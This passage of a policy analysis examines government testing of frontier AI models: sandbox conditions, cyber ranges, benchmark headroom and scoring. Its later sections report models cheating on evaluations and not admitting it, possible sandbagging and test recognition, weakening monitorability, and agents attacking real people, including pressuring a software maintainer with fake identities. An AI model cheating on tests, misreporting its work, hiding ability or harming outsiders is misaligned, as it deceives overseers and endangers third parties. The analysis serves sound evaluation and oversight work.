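Anthropic also attached conditions to the restart. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow certain practices:

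- Run the tests in a hardened sandbox, meaning an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Before the scored runs, have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision.
- Confirm that each task is possible to solve.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

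Some of these practices should make the scores more informative as well as the tests safer, since testers learn nothing about a model's ability from an impossible task. But the checks take time before the first scored run, and two of the practices change what the test measures. One is telling the model to stay within agreed limits, which a criminal wouldn't do. The other is having a monitor end a run early. The model has then neither succeeded nor failed, so a trigger would need a rule for counting such runs.

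The practices also give the developer some influence over the test. If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the testers to judge whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This seems right for research, since it is Anthropic's model that might attack someone. But when the result could restrict Anthropic's product, the company would be helping to set the conditions of its own test.

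### Would developers still cooperate if the results had consequences?

Developers have had good reasons to cooperate so far. In September 2025, NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements after CAISI and AISI found problems in their systems. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the two institutes had "materially improved the security of our systems". The company had help from some of the best red teams in the world, and could fix the problems and still release its product.

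A trigger would change this bargain, because if a high score could delay a release, the developer would have a reason to offer fewer queries, a more guarded version or no access at all. Almost all voluntary testing so far took place when a government result had no automatic consequence, so it provides little evidence of how developers would behave under a trigger.

There are reasons to think many developers would still take part. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in mid-2026 showed that the US government can harm a company far more than testing would, and a developer that refused a test might risk similar treatment. Some developers also want outside checks. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to pace AI development. Such pacing would be hard to verify if governments couldn't examine the models.

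But a voluntary system depends on every important developer agreeing each time. Developers that expect a bad result are the most likely to refuse, and a rule about dangerous models most needs to cover them.

### Open-weight models

Evaluators don't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public. They can download it, run it on their own machines and keep the same version for as long as they like. The developer can't limit or read their queries. They can also see all the text the model produces and try to remove its safeguards by training it further.

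Access to a model's weights lets outside testers run experiments that change the model itself, which they can rarely do otherwise. In October 2026, for example, AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found that the filtering was effective but that further training could sometimes undo it.

Open weights solve nearly every problem in the table except timing, because evaluators get the model when everyone else does. Test results can still help warn defenders or support rules about how companies use the model, but they come too late to prevent its release.

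Kimi K3 was an intermediate case, because AISI and CAISI tested it before its developer released the weights. They found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks, but a hosting problem limited their tests. They wouldn't have had this problem on their own machines. Testers who want results before the weights are released still depend on someone else's servers. After the release, the obstacle is hardware, which is a bigger problem for CAISI than for AISI.

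Tests of open models are also an imperfect guide to closed ones. In July, AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open models from China, matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Evaluators can use open models to practise their methods and find faulty tasks, but a trigger meant for the most capable models will usually have to work on closed ones.

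### DualChem, a benchmark built by Scale AI

CAISI has used outside companies to build some of its tests. On October 28, 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark and the first product of a partnership that began in February 2025. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts compiled them, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale says that earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that could have a good or a bad purpose, since the same process might produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

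Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts', and the models usually answered even when they identified that the information could be misused. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

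DualChem has 600 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to separate models whose true scores differ by 6 or 7 points. The best model still gets a third of the questions wrong, which leaves room to measure improvement.

It is less clear what a high score on DualChem means. Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model, but a question set can't show that without uplift trials, and the expert review that Scale describes checked only the questions.

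DualChem also examines both ability and safeguards. Officials would need to test ability with the safeguards reduced, then rerun the questions on the public version to see which ones it refuses. A rule based on a single score from the public version could classify a dangerous model with a strict filter as having little ability in chemistry.

The partnership took 20 months to produce its first benchmark. That period included a change of direction at CAISI and several changes of leadership, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly Scale can write questions. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, said Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other subjects.

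Fenkell also said that the data is "held out", meaning kept away from models so that they can't learn the answers. Data can be held out whether or not CAISI has its own copy of the questions. If only Scale has them, CAISI can't rerun the test or give it to an independent team without the company's help. With its own copy, CAISI could do both, and could also replace questions and keep the final set from Scale's staff.

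The partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a US agency can contribute staff and facilities but can't pay its partner. This helps explain its appeal to a small agency like CAISI, which gets a benchmark at little cost. Scale gets credibility and a chance at later government business, since it sells testing and evaluation services to public and private customers.

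### Suppliers that also work for developers

Irregular also works with both a developer and a government evaluator, so it has seen how each measures cyber abilities. Anthropic has said that outside partners offer a wider range of environments than it could build alone. CAISI surely needs that help too, since even a company as rich as Anthropic does.

The July incidents show a risk in relying on such a company. The earliest break-in dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open internet connection until late July. Anthropic blamed it on a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that both could have checked the environment and records more thoroughly. When several evaluators use the same supplier, one faulty environment can interrupt all their tests. Building everything inside government wouldn't fully solve the problem, since AISI had an incident in its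 own cyber testing that summer.

Suppliers can also have conflicts of interest. A supplier that earns most of its money from developers has a reason to avoid producing a test that would delay their releases. Scale has a more direct tie to a developer, because Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. A supplier's staff may write secret questions for a government one month and practice tasks for a developer the next. If a high score triggers obligations, a developer that learned which topics the test covered could train its model to refuse or fail on them while leaving related abilities intact.

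None of this shows that Scale or Irregular has skewed a test, and both have a strong interest in protecting their reputation for honest work. But a developer contesting an unfavourable result could point to a supplier's work for its rivals. For example, OpenAI could dispute a restriction based on a test written by a company that Meta partly owns, and the dispute could last for months even if the questions were fair.

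A contractor can write 1,000 questions or build a cyber range, and other experts can inspect the product before anyone uses it. It is much riskier to let the contractor choose the final questions, set the threshold or decide which runs count, because small biases in those choices are hard to spot. Fenkell similarly said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

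That division works only if the government has people who can judge what the contractor delivers. An agency that hires a company because it has no chemists of its own will struggle to notice a poor chemistry question. CAISI's best source of such people may be the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts it convenes from across the government. According to NIST, government evaluators may take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Some of them may know classified details that no supplier could use, such as the step at which amateurs usually fail when making a weapon. They could check whether a benchmark covers that step.

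The taskforce's advice can't replace permanent staff, though. Like people on short secondments, experts with other jobs can review questions but can't maintain a test.

CAISI is also looking for technical ways to rely less on trust. In March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such methods could help because the developer doesn't want to hand over its weights and the government doesn't want to reveal its test questions.

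One general approach is to run the model on the questions in a secure computing environment that neither side can look into, and to release only the results both have agreed to share. The developer would never see the questions, and the testers would never get the model's weights. Cyber tests are harder to run this way than question sets, because someone has to read long records of what the model did to check the score. The developer would also still have to agree to put its model into the environment.

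## How quickly do the tests become too easy?

AISI's cyber tests now become too easy for the strongest models within months. Its newest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to build, and OpenAI's models broke into it the first time AISI used it. Biology and chemistry question sets also have less room left to measure improvement, and the laboratory trials that could replace them are too slow to keep up with new models.

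### From hacking contests to simulated networks

AISI began in 2023 by asking models about hacking in a chat window and soon moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, some from public contests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that when hundreds of people have played a contest, testers can use their solving times as a human baseline for each task's difficulty, but that players also post their solutions online, and models may have been trained on them. AISI also commissioned private tasks, and then needed people to try them to get a baseline.

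Both kinds of task leave out much of a real intrusion. They mostly use Linux servers, although many companies run Windows. Every machine can usually connect to every other, so the model has little exploring to do. The tasks rarely include false trails or monitoring software that might catch the intruder. Finding a hidden piece of text also doesn't show that a model could get stolen data out of a network.

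By early 2025, AISI was building its own ranges because, Ghanem said, the existing ones were designed to train people or to test older kinds of AI. He suspected good ranges were scarce because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks. Some tools assemble ranges automatically, but they have trouble adding the details that link parts of a network, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another section. AISI's engineers instead ran complete virtual computers on dedicated servers, which let them imitate a company closely but took much more work.

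Scores rose quickly on both the tasks and the ranges. In the table, dates from April 2026 on are those of the published results.

| Date | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Apprentice-level tasks | Below 9% |
| Late 2025 | Apprentice-level tasks | About 50% |
| April 2026 | Expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025 | Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time |
| April 2026 | "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview finishes 3 of 10 attempts |
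| May 2026 | "The Last Ones" | A newer version of Mythos Preview finishes 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | "The Last Ones" | The best model finishes 7 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes 12 of 12 |

### "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. To complete the attack, a model moves through about 20 machines in four sections of the network, then steals data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues describe nine milestones along the way, so testers can give partial credit.

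Partial scores gave some warning before any model finished the test. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish. AISI also warned there that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

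AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many attempts. The newer version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment that the April version had failed to finish. With only ten attempts, luck may explain part of the rise. But both gains came from a newer version of the same model, so a test can move closer to being too easy without any developer announcing a new model.

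By the summer, AISI's warning had largely come true. In their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, which left them only three or four steps to gain. Four closed models had finished the range. The best two finished it in six and seven of ten attempts, a difference far too small to show which was stronger. Kimi K3, which finished once, was released just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

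The range still works for weaker models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11, so the test separated them from each other and from the leaders. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months, so a test can stay useful for them for several months after it becomes too easy for the closed ones. Such a test can support a rule about open-weight models, but a trigger for the most capable models needs a harder test.

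### Zero Energy

AISI has built "a series of harder ranges" since April, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy is the hardest so far. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

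The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range has separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on each machine. The model starts with a network connection but no login. It has to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them.

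In "The Last Ones", the builders planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. They planted no route into Zero Energy, so a model has to find one they don't know about. AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI reported that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

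A rule for models that can break into this network at least half the time would clearly have covered the models with perfect scores. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% interval of about 76% to 100%, and 11 in 11 give 74% to 100%. But scores went from zero to perfect in one generation of models, so evaluators couldn't have seen from them that models were approaching the threshold. Evaluators also can't tell from perfect scores whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, or how much stronger the next model is.

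The two models still differ in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Recording time and cost can keep a test informative for a while after every strong model passes it, though both depend partly on the developer's prices and servers. The costs also support the earlier estimate for a reliable cyber test, which assumed a low figure of $85 per range run and a middle figure of $425.

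AISI misconfigured a router, which made the range easier than it had intended. Models could pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will isolate the network better and test models from both outside and inside it. AISI also had to switch off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in its virtual machines. Fixing these problems may restore some headroom for less than the cost of a new range. In a legal dispute, though, a developer could argue that its model had passed an easier test than the one in the rule.

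Leaving out a planted route makes the test more realistic but makes failure harder to interpret, because testers can't be sure anyone can get in until a model or a person does. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became much more informative once the Astra models had shown that a way in existed. One of Anthropic's conditions for restarting outside cyber tests in August was that testers confirm each task is possible. It's hard to see how they could do that for a new range of this kind without first having experts break into it.

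### How fast the horizon doubles

AISI also tracks progress by estimating models' 80% time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks. Testers fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then find the task length at which the rate drops to 80%. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May, AISI couldn't say whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

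The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, a related but broader field. This similar result supports the estimate, but the two organisations test many of the same models and use similar methods, so their results could share some errors.

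By May, a bigger problem was that the tasks were too short. The longest in AISI's suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small token budget. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time when AISI lifted the limit. When a model succeeds at every length, its success rate never falls to 80% within the range of the tasks, and testers have to guess the task length at which it would.

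Six tasks are also too few for a firm result. If each task counts as one observation, six successes out of six give a 95% interval of 61% to 100%, so they don't show that the model would succeed on at least 80% of similar tasks. Showing that would take successes on 16 out of 16 long tasks.

AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because it keeps scores low enough to measure a horizon. If the test triggered obligations, the same approach would keep an old test in use by giving the model fewer tokens than an attacker could afford.

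### Estimating a test's remaining life

A simple formula shows how long a set of tasks might last:

L = T × log2(Hmax / H)

L is the remaining life in months, T the doubling time, Hmax the length of the longest task and H the current horizon. The logarithm is the number of times the horizon must double to reach the longest task. If the longest task takes 16 hours and the horizon is 4 hours, two doublings remain.

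Suppose the longest task takes 20 hours, as "The Last Ones" does. A larger token budget raises the horizon, and AISI's July figures were roughly 2 hours with the small budget and 14 hours with the large one. The remaining life then depends mostly on the choice of budget:

| Current horizon | Life if T is 8 months | Life if T is 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | 27 months | 16 months |
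| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 4 months | 2 months |

The example is an illustration using AISI's figures, not an AISI forecast. It mixes two kinds of test, since the horizons come from narrow tasks and the 20 hours from a range. Ranges seem harder than their length suggests, because the model that solved every 12-hour task still failed four of its ten attempts at "The Last Ones". If Hmax is set to the narrow suite's 12-hour limit, the small-budget estimate falls to 12 months. The large-budget horizon of 14 hours is already past that limit, so it was an extrapolation unless AISI had added longer tasks by July.

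T should also come from tests with the same token budget as H. AISI measured the 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens, and progress looks faster with a larger budget, so the two-month estimate for the 14-hour case is probably too long. Progress may also slow, which would make every test last longer, or jump again as it did in April, which could use up a year's headroom at once.

Counting from July, the period given by the large-budget estimate ends in September, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That model broke into Zero Energy on every completed run, so it would presumably have little trouble with "The Last Ones", which makes the estimate about right. One match is weak evidence for the formula, but officials planning a cyber trigger should still give more weight to the shorter estimates, because attackers can afford the larger budget.

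Designers can also use the formula to work out how hard a new range needs to be. If a range takes five months to build and should then last a year, they have to allow for 17 months of progress. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would grow about 12-fold in that time. If it is 14 hours when work starts, the range would need a task that takes an expert about 170 hours, or more than four working weeks. If the designers aimed for only twice the starting horizon, models would catch up before the range was ready.

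### Why each replacement costs more

Longer tasks take longer to build, and experts also need longer to attempt them. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few human timings for the six longest. By January 2026, METR had 31 software tasks of 8 hours or more but had measured human times for only five of them.

Estimating how long a task takes people requires little effort, but the estimates can be badly wrong for work that nobody has tried. If a task believed to take 20 hours really takes 10, the remaining life given by the formula falls by one doubling time, or 4.7 months. A legal threshold expressed as a horizon would be wrong by a similar factor if testers had misjudged most of the long tasks. Timing people as they do the tasks reduces this error, but the cost rises in proportion to the length of the tasks.

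The next table shows the cost of having three experts attempt each of 16 long tasks, the minimum number from the earlier calculation. The table is based on three guesses: experts are paid $100 an hour, they work a 40-hour week, and there are enough of them to make all the attempts at once.

| Length of each task | Expert hours | Cost | Shortest time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 576 | $58,000 | 2 days |
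| 170 hours | 8,160 | $816,000 | 4 weeks |
| 480 hours | 23,040 | $2.3 million | 12 weeks |

The work in the last row would use almost a quarter of CAISI's $10 million budget. Finding the people may be even harder, because the work needs 48 experts at once, and Ghanem's point about defenders applies to them too. A company is unlikely to lend its best security engineer for 12 weeks to attack a test network. Public contests could once supply such timings for free, but few players would spend three months on one, and players would publish the solutions.

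A government can save money by having fewer experts try each task, or by timing only some tasks and estimating the times for the others, but both make the threshold easier to dispute.

Securing the tests also takes more work. A model that can break into a hardened network might also break out of a poorly isolated test, so builders have to secure the range to protect outside systems. Part of the five months spent on Zero Energy went to securing it. On October 1, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

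AISI could also make tests harder without making them longer by adding human or software defenders. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching for an intruder. A live team would make the test more realistic and would probably restore a good deal of headroom. But at 15 hours per run, 100 runs would take about 1,500 hours for each person on watch, and the results would depend on how alert the team was. Software defenders would be cheaper and more consistent, but AISI would have to update them as attackers improve.

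Even if a range takes five months to build and stays useful for only two, AISI could always have a fresh one by building two or three at once. This seems possible, since it has more than 100 technical staff and has already built several ranges since April. CAISI, with perhaps 16 people for all its testing, could hardly do it alone.

### Biology and chemistry

Models passed human experts earlier in biology than in most areas of cyber security. According to AISI, models first outscored people with doctorates on its open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts. The experts scored 38%, so the best models reached about 61% and still had room to improve. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90% above the expert baseline of 44%, or about 83%, which left little room to improve.

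New question sets can fairly cheaply restore room for scores to rise, as CAISI's DualChem has done in chemistry. But once models know more than most specialists, officials mainly want to find out whether that knowledge helps someone do laboratory work, and harder questions can't measure that.

Tasks with several stages stay difficult for models longer than questions do. In late 2025, models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but they still struggled to complete the design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI had also written image-based questions about laboratory problems that novices face. Models gave much worse advice than experts on these questions until mid-2025, when they began to outperform the experts.

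Laboratory work is the most direct test and the slowest. AISI first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024. In December 2025 it reported that laboratory work had confirmed that some of these protocols were feasible, although it may have done the work months earlier. It also reported internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

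A trial of this kind needs volunteers, safety training, laboratory space and time for the experiments, which can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. If all this takes six months, a trial that began with GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 would have finished after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Testers can speed up a trial only to a point, because they can't make cells grow faster.

Old results can still be useful when they show danger. If an older model helped novices make something hazardous, a stronger model with similar safeguards probably would too, and officials could reasonably act before repeating the trial. A reassuring result doesn't carry over, because the new model may supply the help that the old one couldn't. Last year's trial could therefore trigger restrictions on a new model, but it couldn't prove that the model is safe.

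### The pace of government

The table lists several of the official processes described earlier. Its last two columns show how many times longer the cyber horizon would become during each one if the trend held.

| Process | Time | Growth if T is 8 months | Growth if T is 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US executive order's deadline for tests and a threshold | 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
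| Public comment on NIST's draft about uplift trials | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Building Zero Energy | 5 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| One annual budget | 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| CAISI's partnership with Scale, up to its first benchmark | 20 months | 5.7 times | 19 times |

The executive order's deadline was short enough to keep up with the models but probably too short for agencies to build good tests. If a range like Zero Energy takes five months to build, agencies that started from nothing on June 2 couldn't have had one ready by August 1. They must have either relied on tests that already existed or were well under way, or settled for something simpler.

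Ordinary rule-making has the opposite problem, because a rule may cover many more models when it takes effect than when officials proposed it. Suppose officials had proposed a rule in April 2026 to restrict any model that could finish "The Last Ones", and the rule took 18 months to come into force. It would have covered one model when they proposed it, and at least four closed models and an open-weight one by the summer. By October 2027 it would probably cover most new models of any importance. That might be right if each of them is dangerous enough to need restricting. But if officials had meant to restrict only a few exceptional models, they would have accidentally written a general licensing rule.

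A law could avoid this by describing the ability that matters and letting an agency replace the test. The agency would still have to show that the old and new tests put the threshold in the same place. Testers usually do this by giving both tests to the same models and comparing the scores, but that works only if some models score in the middle on each test. On the new range, Zero Energy, every reported model either failed completely or succeeded on all its completed runs, so testers can't use those scores to match a level on Zero Energy to one on "The Last Ones". Until they find models that succeed some of the time, a developer could argue that the agency had changed the rule along with the test.

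## Can a score be trusted when models break the rules of the test?

Officials can rely on a score only if testers have checked how the model got it. Every model that AISI checked in a 2026 study had tried to cheat, and METR could not give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. Models can also score below their real ability, which is harder to detect. Evaluators have also had trouble running their most dangerous tests safely.

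### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

When a model completes a task, testers usually conclude that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such results as lower bounds on ability. That conclusion doesn't follow if the model got the answer in a way that didn't require the ability being tested.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on July 21, 2026, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal through an unintended shortcut. The model need not intend to deceive. The models were working on capture-the-flag tasks, which required them to hack within limits. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target or probed the test software for the answer.

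AISI ran each of five models 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Another AI model acted as a monitor and read the transcript of each run, meaning the full record of the model's reasoning and actions. The Decoder gives the share of runs in which the monitor found an attempt to cheat:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Approximate number out of 475 |
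|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

That makes about 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. The true rate is probably higher, because the monitor can miss cases. Stronger models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI concluded that how a developer trains a model has a large effect on cheating, so evaluators can't assume that the problem will fade as models improve.

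AISI didn't publish an estimate of how much cheating would have changed the scores. Its staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and as far as they know, no cheating inflated a result. As a rough upper limit, counting every detected attempt as a success would have added between 8 and 14 percentage points, assuming the model would otherwise have failed those runs. An increase of that size would move a model from 45% to above a 50% threshold.

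AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the models' reasoning wasn't enough to catch cheating either, because they often cheated without writing anything about it. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

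### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Once testers find the cheating, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 40 and cheats on 20. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if testers discard those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success.

METR (2026) faced this choice in June, when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. The last column of the table shows the outcome under an invented rule that restricts models with a horizon of 50 hours or more.

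| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Result under the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not restricted |
| Discards the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Restricted |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Restricted |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The highest is nearly seven working weeks.

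The scores are so far apart because a strong model's time horizon depends mostly on its results on the longest tasks. When METR discarded the runs in which the model cheated, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

The intervals understate the uncertainty because they show how much chance might have affected the result, given the method, but leave out doubt about whether the method was right. Under METR's standard method, the whole interval is below 50 hours, so an official who saw only that row would think the matter settled.

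Each method makes an assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have solved the task within the rules, and counting it as failure assumes that it couldn't. But a model that could have solved the task may have found the shortcut first. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that they were much like the rest, which is unlikely if models cheat more when they are stuck.

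In a cyber test, a shortcut can also be evidence of the dangerous ability. A model that looks up the answer online hasn't shown that it can hack. But a model that breaks into the testers' systems to get the answer has, and a rule about cyber attacks ought to cover that ability even though the model failed the task as set.

The scoring rule also affects developers' incentives. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats a lot may escape a restriction that would apply to an equally capable honest model. But a developer can object if cheating counts as success, because officials would be restricting its model for work the model never did. A legal test therefore needs a fixed scoring rule before the first run, because afterwards both sides will know which rule favours them. It also needs fixed instructions, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

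Testers could close the loophole and run the task again, which would give better evidence than any of the three methods. But this takes time, and the model may find another loophole.

METR had no reliable score for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This approach is sensible for expert advice but would be a weak basis for triggering obligations automatically, especially since the developer supplied some of the evidence. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

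### Models that score below their ability

Poor elicitation can make a model score below its ability. A model may also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Either could let a dangerous model stay below a threshold. No public report appears to show a model lowering its score on a government test to avoid a restriction, but evaluators might not notice if one did.

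In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared several models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Training the models further on a correct example of the task brought out the underperforming models' hidden ability, but it sometimes raised the other models' scores too.

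That side effect makes further training a poor way to tell whether a model deliberately scored low. This matters less when a score triggers obligations, because officials want to know the most a model can do, whatever the reason for its low score. Access is a bigger obstacle, since evaluators can rarely train a closed model.

Models can also work out details about who is testing them. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. Neither result shows that a model deliberately underperformed, but a model would need to recognize a test to hold back only when tested.

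GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. Outside testers can't rule this out with ordinary tests before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

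Detection may also be getting harder. On December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening in its pre-release tests. Some had weakened faster than AISI expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

### AISI's incident in July

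A model that ignores the limits of a test can also harm people outside it. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI ran seven models on an old and a new cyber range to compare the two. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that human vigilance, more than any technical barrier, had prevented some of the worst outcomes.

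AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, so the agents didn't escape from their sandbox. In the contractors' tests that summer, by contrast, models reached the internet because of a mistake.

AISI made mistakes too. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in runs with the right instructions.

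General security monitoring, not a system built to watch the test, raised the alarm on July 28. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

If an obligation had depended on this test, AISI would have had to decide how to score the affected runs, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Discarding them would have removed about a fifth of Mythos 5's results.

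### Did Mythos 5 treat its targets as simulated?

At first, AISI couldn't say how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario. On October 23, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

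The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes one of the experiments. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the model attacked just as often.

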